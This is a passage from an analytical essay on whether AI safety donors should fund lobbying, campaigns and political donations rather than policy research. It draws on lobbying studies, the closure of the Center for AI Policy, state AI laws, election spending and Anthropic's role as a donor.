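| The side that lobbies more on an issue is slightly more likely to win | 60% |

The second and last conclusions can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, if the two sides usually have similar resources, as Baumgartner and colleagues found. After publication, Lerner withdrew the conclusion about unnoticed issues and said he no longer thought donors should use it to decide where to give.

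The review covers direct lobbying of Congress, but not campaign contributions, grassroots campaigns, or lobbying of agencies and state governments. Lerner considered the evidence much worse than in other areas of social science. He also found almost no published studies with null results, so he warned against using the published studies to estimate the size of lobbying's effect.

He still made a rough estimate of what a donor might achieve by lobbying. He assumed that lobbying for a policy would cost between $20,000 and $10 million, raise its chance of adoption by up to 5 percentage points, and do harm one time in ten. In his simulation, the median cost of saving a year of healthy life was $879. The results ranged from $28 million per year of healthy life at one end to campaigns that did more harm than good at the other.

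Lerner called these assumptions conservative, but the one about probability was not. He assumed that a campaign with a median cost of about $450,000 gains 2.5 points on average, while Kang's estimates imply about 0.03 points for the same money. With her figure, Lerner's median cost estimate would rise from $879 to tens of thousands of dollars. A reader who worked for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, suggested that the average might mean little anyway, because some policies are nearly hopeless and others are nearly certain to pass if someone pushes them. If so, a donor's success depends mostly on choosing the right policy.

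Lerner's third conclusion is bad news for most safety advocates, because they usually want new laws. cainhillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* reports figures from the political scientist Christine Mahoney, who asked American lobbyists how well they had done. Eighty-one percent of those defending the status quo reported some success, compared with 41 percent of those seeking change. Lobbyists fully achieved their aims 60 percent of the time on niche issues but only 7 percent of the time on issues that affected the whole economy or society. None fully achieved their aims on issues that had received more than 50 news stories.

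This evidence comes from lobbyists' own reports on only 65 cases, and the news stories may just be a sign that an issue was already hard to win. Even so, a broad federal law on frontier AI has almost every feature associated with failure. Safety groups have an easier task defending state laws against preemption, where they have had their clearest wins.

### Research or advocacy?

The debate over whether safety donors should fund more advocacy became public in May 2025, when the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was running out of money. CAIP was a 501(c)(4) that asked Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI models and a government office able to block their release. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP* (2025) that it needed at least $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. Eight funders had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient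 Giving), Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic. CAIP closed later that year.

Green-Lowe said none of the funders gave him a specific criticism. Some told him that other projects looked more promising, or that they no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. A year earlier, several donors had each promised six-figure sums after a half-hour call.

Green-Lowe then wrote a series of posts arguing that the whole field puts research ahead of advocacy when it should do the reverse. He distinguishes a central task from a supporting one. A building firm with a thousand carpenters needs a surveyor, but a firm with two workers should have both building. In AI policy, he argues, the central task is to persuade officials to change companies' incentives, and research only supports that work. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) answers those who would rather wait until they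 know which policies are best. Green-Lowe thinks it is already clear that a developer should have to check with someone else, such as an auditor or insurer, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

He criticizes research on AI policy that never mentions an actual law. He has no complaint about technical research, and agrees that companies will adopt much of it voluntarily.

Advocates need good policies to promote, because lobbying for a badly designed bill may do harm. Policy research can help by producing the thresholds and definitions that determine whom a law covers. But a paper changes nothing if no official reads it, and another study of a question that already has a good answer adds little.

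Some readers thought CAIP's closure reflected problems with CAIP more than with advocacy. One replied that outsiders should suspect a good reason when every major funder has declined a group, because funders rarely publish their criticisms. A co-founder had left within a year, and a former employee later blamed hiring too fast and confusion over strategy. Green-Lowe answered that funders seemed to reward groups whose bills came close to passing, whereas CAIP's bills were less likely to pass but would do much more good if they did.

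Neither side could have settled this with evidence. At $1.6 million a year, CAIP needed to raise the chance of passing a law worth $5 billion by only 0.032 percentage points a year, or about one in 3,000, to cover its costs. No evaluator can detect an effect that small, so funders have to judge the people and the plan. They may well judge research more confidently because most of them know it better. CAIP also lasted only about two years, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbyists were more likely to have won after four years than after two.

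### Where the money goes now

Research still gets most of the safety money. The ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate counts only AI policy workers, not technical researchers, so advocacy's share of all safety funding is probably far below the 22 percent it suggests. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* cites Tristan Williams, who worked for CAIP, as arguing that donors neglect this work. Williams estimated that direct advocacy got between 1 and 15 percent of the money, with a best guess of 2.5 percent. That share of the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026 would be about $46 million.

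| Recipient | Main work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Technical research | $160 million from Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Technical research | More than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI | Data and forecasts on AI | $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving |
| Public First Action | Public campaigns and elections | More than $100 million raised in total |
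| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbying and policy research | $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | $310,000 spent on lobbying in 2025 |

The figures for research grants come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 account of its plans, and the last two figures come from *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), a post urging individuals to fund 501(c)(4)s. The post found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient made in 2025. A reader pointed out at least five more, each above $1 million, and the post's author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a weak way to find them. The missing grants all seem to have gone to charities, so the point about 501(c)(4)s may still hold.

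Public First Action has raised about twice the $46 million estimate for a year of direct advocacy, mostly from sources other than the usual safety funders. AI safety advocacy as a whole now has money, although a small lobbying group may still struggle to raise $1 million.

Coefficient Giving now says more about policy than it used to. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced a new team for US AI policy. Watney wants philanthropy to build up institutions that prepare good policy ideas in advance and supply people who can debate them. That sounds more like funding think tanks than funding campaigns. Coefficient can legally fund groups that lobby, as the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows, but *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that concern for its reputation makes it cautious about political fights.

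Other funders have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking, wants to support efforts to restrict AI, including liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The fund was one of the Center for AI Policy's main supporters, and it recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round.

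Humanity AI, a separate coalition of ten foundations, has promised $500 million over five years (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, 2025). Its early grants include $500,000 to the AI Now Institute for policy research and $500,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology for civil rights work (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). These groups mostly worry about AI's effects on workers and civil liberties, but they sometimes want the same laws as people who fear a catastrophe. Safety donors may therefore benefit from their advocacy without funding it.

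### Which tactics have worked?

Advocates often report meetings, briefings and endorsements as achievements. CAIP counted 406 meetings with congressional offices and said that three offices had accepted its changes to their bills, such as one giving a safety office more power. Green-Lowe would not name the three offices because that would break Washington's norms, and none of the bills passed. The meetings are good evidence that CAIP had access, but it is impossible to check whether it changed any policy.

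He also credited CAIP with shifting press coverage of AI safety groups from suspicious to supportive. Many other groups were talking to journalists over the same two years, and AI was changing quickly, so CAIP's contribution could be anywhere from substantial to none.

Work on obscure provisions has had some famous successes. Lerner describes how Terry Dawson, an adviser to a House committee, apparently persuaded its chairman to add a clause to a 1991 bill requiring NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. Astronomers now track most of the largest ones. Lerner also describes how two foundations funded research on securing Soviet nuclear weapons. One of the researchers, Ashton Carter, briefed two senators and apparently helped write the law that followed.

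These examples show how much a conversation can achieve, but Lerner picked them because they succeeded, and Dawson already worked for the committee. A study of universities that lobbied for earmarks, by John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman, provides better evidence. It found that each additional dollar they spent on lobbying brought in about $5, but only for universities with a representative on the committees that allocate the money. This suggests that a safety group would do better to find a well-placed ally before hiring a lobbyist.

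The best-documented cases of AI safety advocacy involve state bills. In California, an outside group can be a bill's official sponsor, which usually means it proposed the bill or helped write it. The Secure AI Project, a small advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53 and worked with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act. Both became law. The legislators might have found other help, and both laws ended up weaker than earlier proposals. Still, the group did identifiable work on specific bills that passed, which is more than most advocates can show. The main danger is that Congress will override the state laws, so part of their value depends on groups that defend them in Washington.

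Efforts to defend state AI laws have worked so far, but it is hard to say who deserves the credit. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on those laws, so no single organisation can have been decisive in the final vote. Safety groups may have mattered more in the days before it, when senators were still negotiating a compromise, but unions, churches and the music industry also opposed the moratorium.

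Public campaigns are even harder to judge. ControlAI has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*. Another group, Humans First, held public meetings in ten cities to make a conservative case for restraining AI companies. Public opinion has moved the way these groups wanted, but voters seem angriest about data centres, and few donors concerned about catastrophe funded campaigns against those. Campaigns can also offend people. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it does not want to support work that would "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Defenders of campaigning usually argue that legislators rarely take on powerful companies unless voters care, and the 2026 elections support this argument.

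The boldest claims are about election spending. *Stop donating to AI safety research* quotes an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, that gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The post repeats this estimate without having checked it. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* gives a possible reason for the difference. Most political money comes from groups that want one party to win and don't mind what its candidates think about any particular issue, so a group that cares about only one issue can have much more influence on that issue.

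The record of spending on candidates is less encouraging. In 2022, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a House candidate in Oregon who wanted to prevent pandemics. Flynn lost badly, and the source of the money became an issue in the race. By Stan's count, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores in 2026, and he also lost. That $15 million would have funded CAIP for about nine years.

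The Democratic wave explains the AI industry's losses in the November elections better than Public First's advertising does, although Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The best defence of the network is that legislators may feel safer sponsoring AI bills if they expect help when the industry attacks them, but nobody has tested this.

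Direct gifts to candidates look more promising than super PAC spending. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave enough directly to candidates to help decide some congressional races. *Coming Around to Political Donations* explains why one safety donor decided to make such gifts his main form of giving. Foundations can't give to candidates, and a billionaire can give each candidate no more than anyone else can. A few thousand dollars from an ordinary donor is therefore harder to replace in a campaign than in research, where a large funder could easily cover it.

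### Polarisation and bad laws

Advocacy can do harm, and donors often give this as a reason to prefer research. One risk is that AI safety becomes associated with one political party. A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that this had already begun under President Biden. Advocates took their proposals to his administration, which included some of them in a 2023 executive order, and many Republicans then opposed ideas they had previously had no strong view on.

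Green-Lowe thought the Republicans' opposition was shallow, and events since then mostly support him. Trump cancelled Biden's order but set up his own voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026, and a Republican leads the work on the FRONTIER Act in the House. Green-Lowe advised endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. That protects the cause, but it also gives each party a veto, which is a serious drawback for people who think there is little time left.

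Funders can make the problem worse by supporting only one political side. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy's main funder, Good Ventures, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. His team sent such projects to other donors instead. If those donors don't fund them, the groups that remain will lean left, even if nobody intends it.

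The other danger is a law that turns out badly. Green-Lowe wanted to focus on Congress because it very rarely repeals its own laws, so a victory lasts, but this also makes a mistake hard to undo. An audit rule written for today's models could become useless or even harmful as the technology changes, while companies and officials get used to it and defend it. Advocates can reduce the risk by asking for laws that expire unless Congress renews them. They also point out that Congress may regulate AI after the next accident whether or not advocates are ready, and that a bill written in a panic would probably be worse than one prepared in advance.

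### Anthropic's money

Safety advocacy now depends heavily on a company that the proposed laws would apply to. Anthropic's $40 million is almost 40 percent of what Public First Action has raised. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "flexible regulation". That position is respectable, but a company hoping to avoid strict rules would also take it.

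Anthropic's money can influence a group even if Anthropic gives no orders. A group that hopes for another $20 million may avoid supporting policies that would hurt its donor, such as a pause in building more powerful models. It may prefer transparency rules, which Anthropic already mostly follows. Opponents can also dismiss everything the group says as an attempt by Anthropic to burden its competitors.

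Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects that Public First Action passes money to super PACs without naming all of its donors. Transformer accepts that a group that only educates the public may have less need to disclose its donors. Anthropic announced its own gifts, but if voters can't see who else gives, they can't tell how much other donors dilute Anthropic's interests.

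The conflict of interest extends beyond one company's donations. Anthropic employees, whose wealth depends on the company's share price, are likely to become some of the largest safety donors. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that such ties make funders reluctant to support groups that would slow AI down, but noted that Tallinn had funded CAIP anyway.

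Some funders have tried to remove this conflict of interest. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it would by default donate its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants would not depend on those companies' profits. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Both funders give up money by doing this. If Public First Action had refused Anthropic's $40 million, it would have had about $60 million to oppose a better-funded industry network, and no other donor had offered to make up the difference.

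It is therefore defensible for Public First Action to take Anthropic's money, as long as it stays willing to disagree with the company. Anthropic has supported rules that its larger rivals opposed, so the two organizations may want many of the same things for now, but that will not always be true. Federal bills that could block a model's release, or require outside inspectors to approve a company's safety measures, would cost Anthropic far more than a transparency law. If Public First Action campaigns for a strict version of such a bill after Anthropic has asked for a weaker one, donors will have good evidence that the group is independent.
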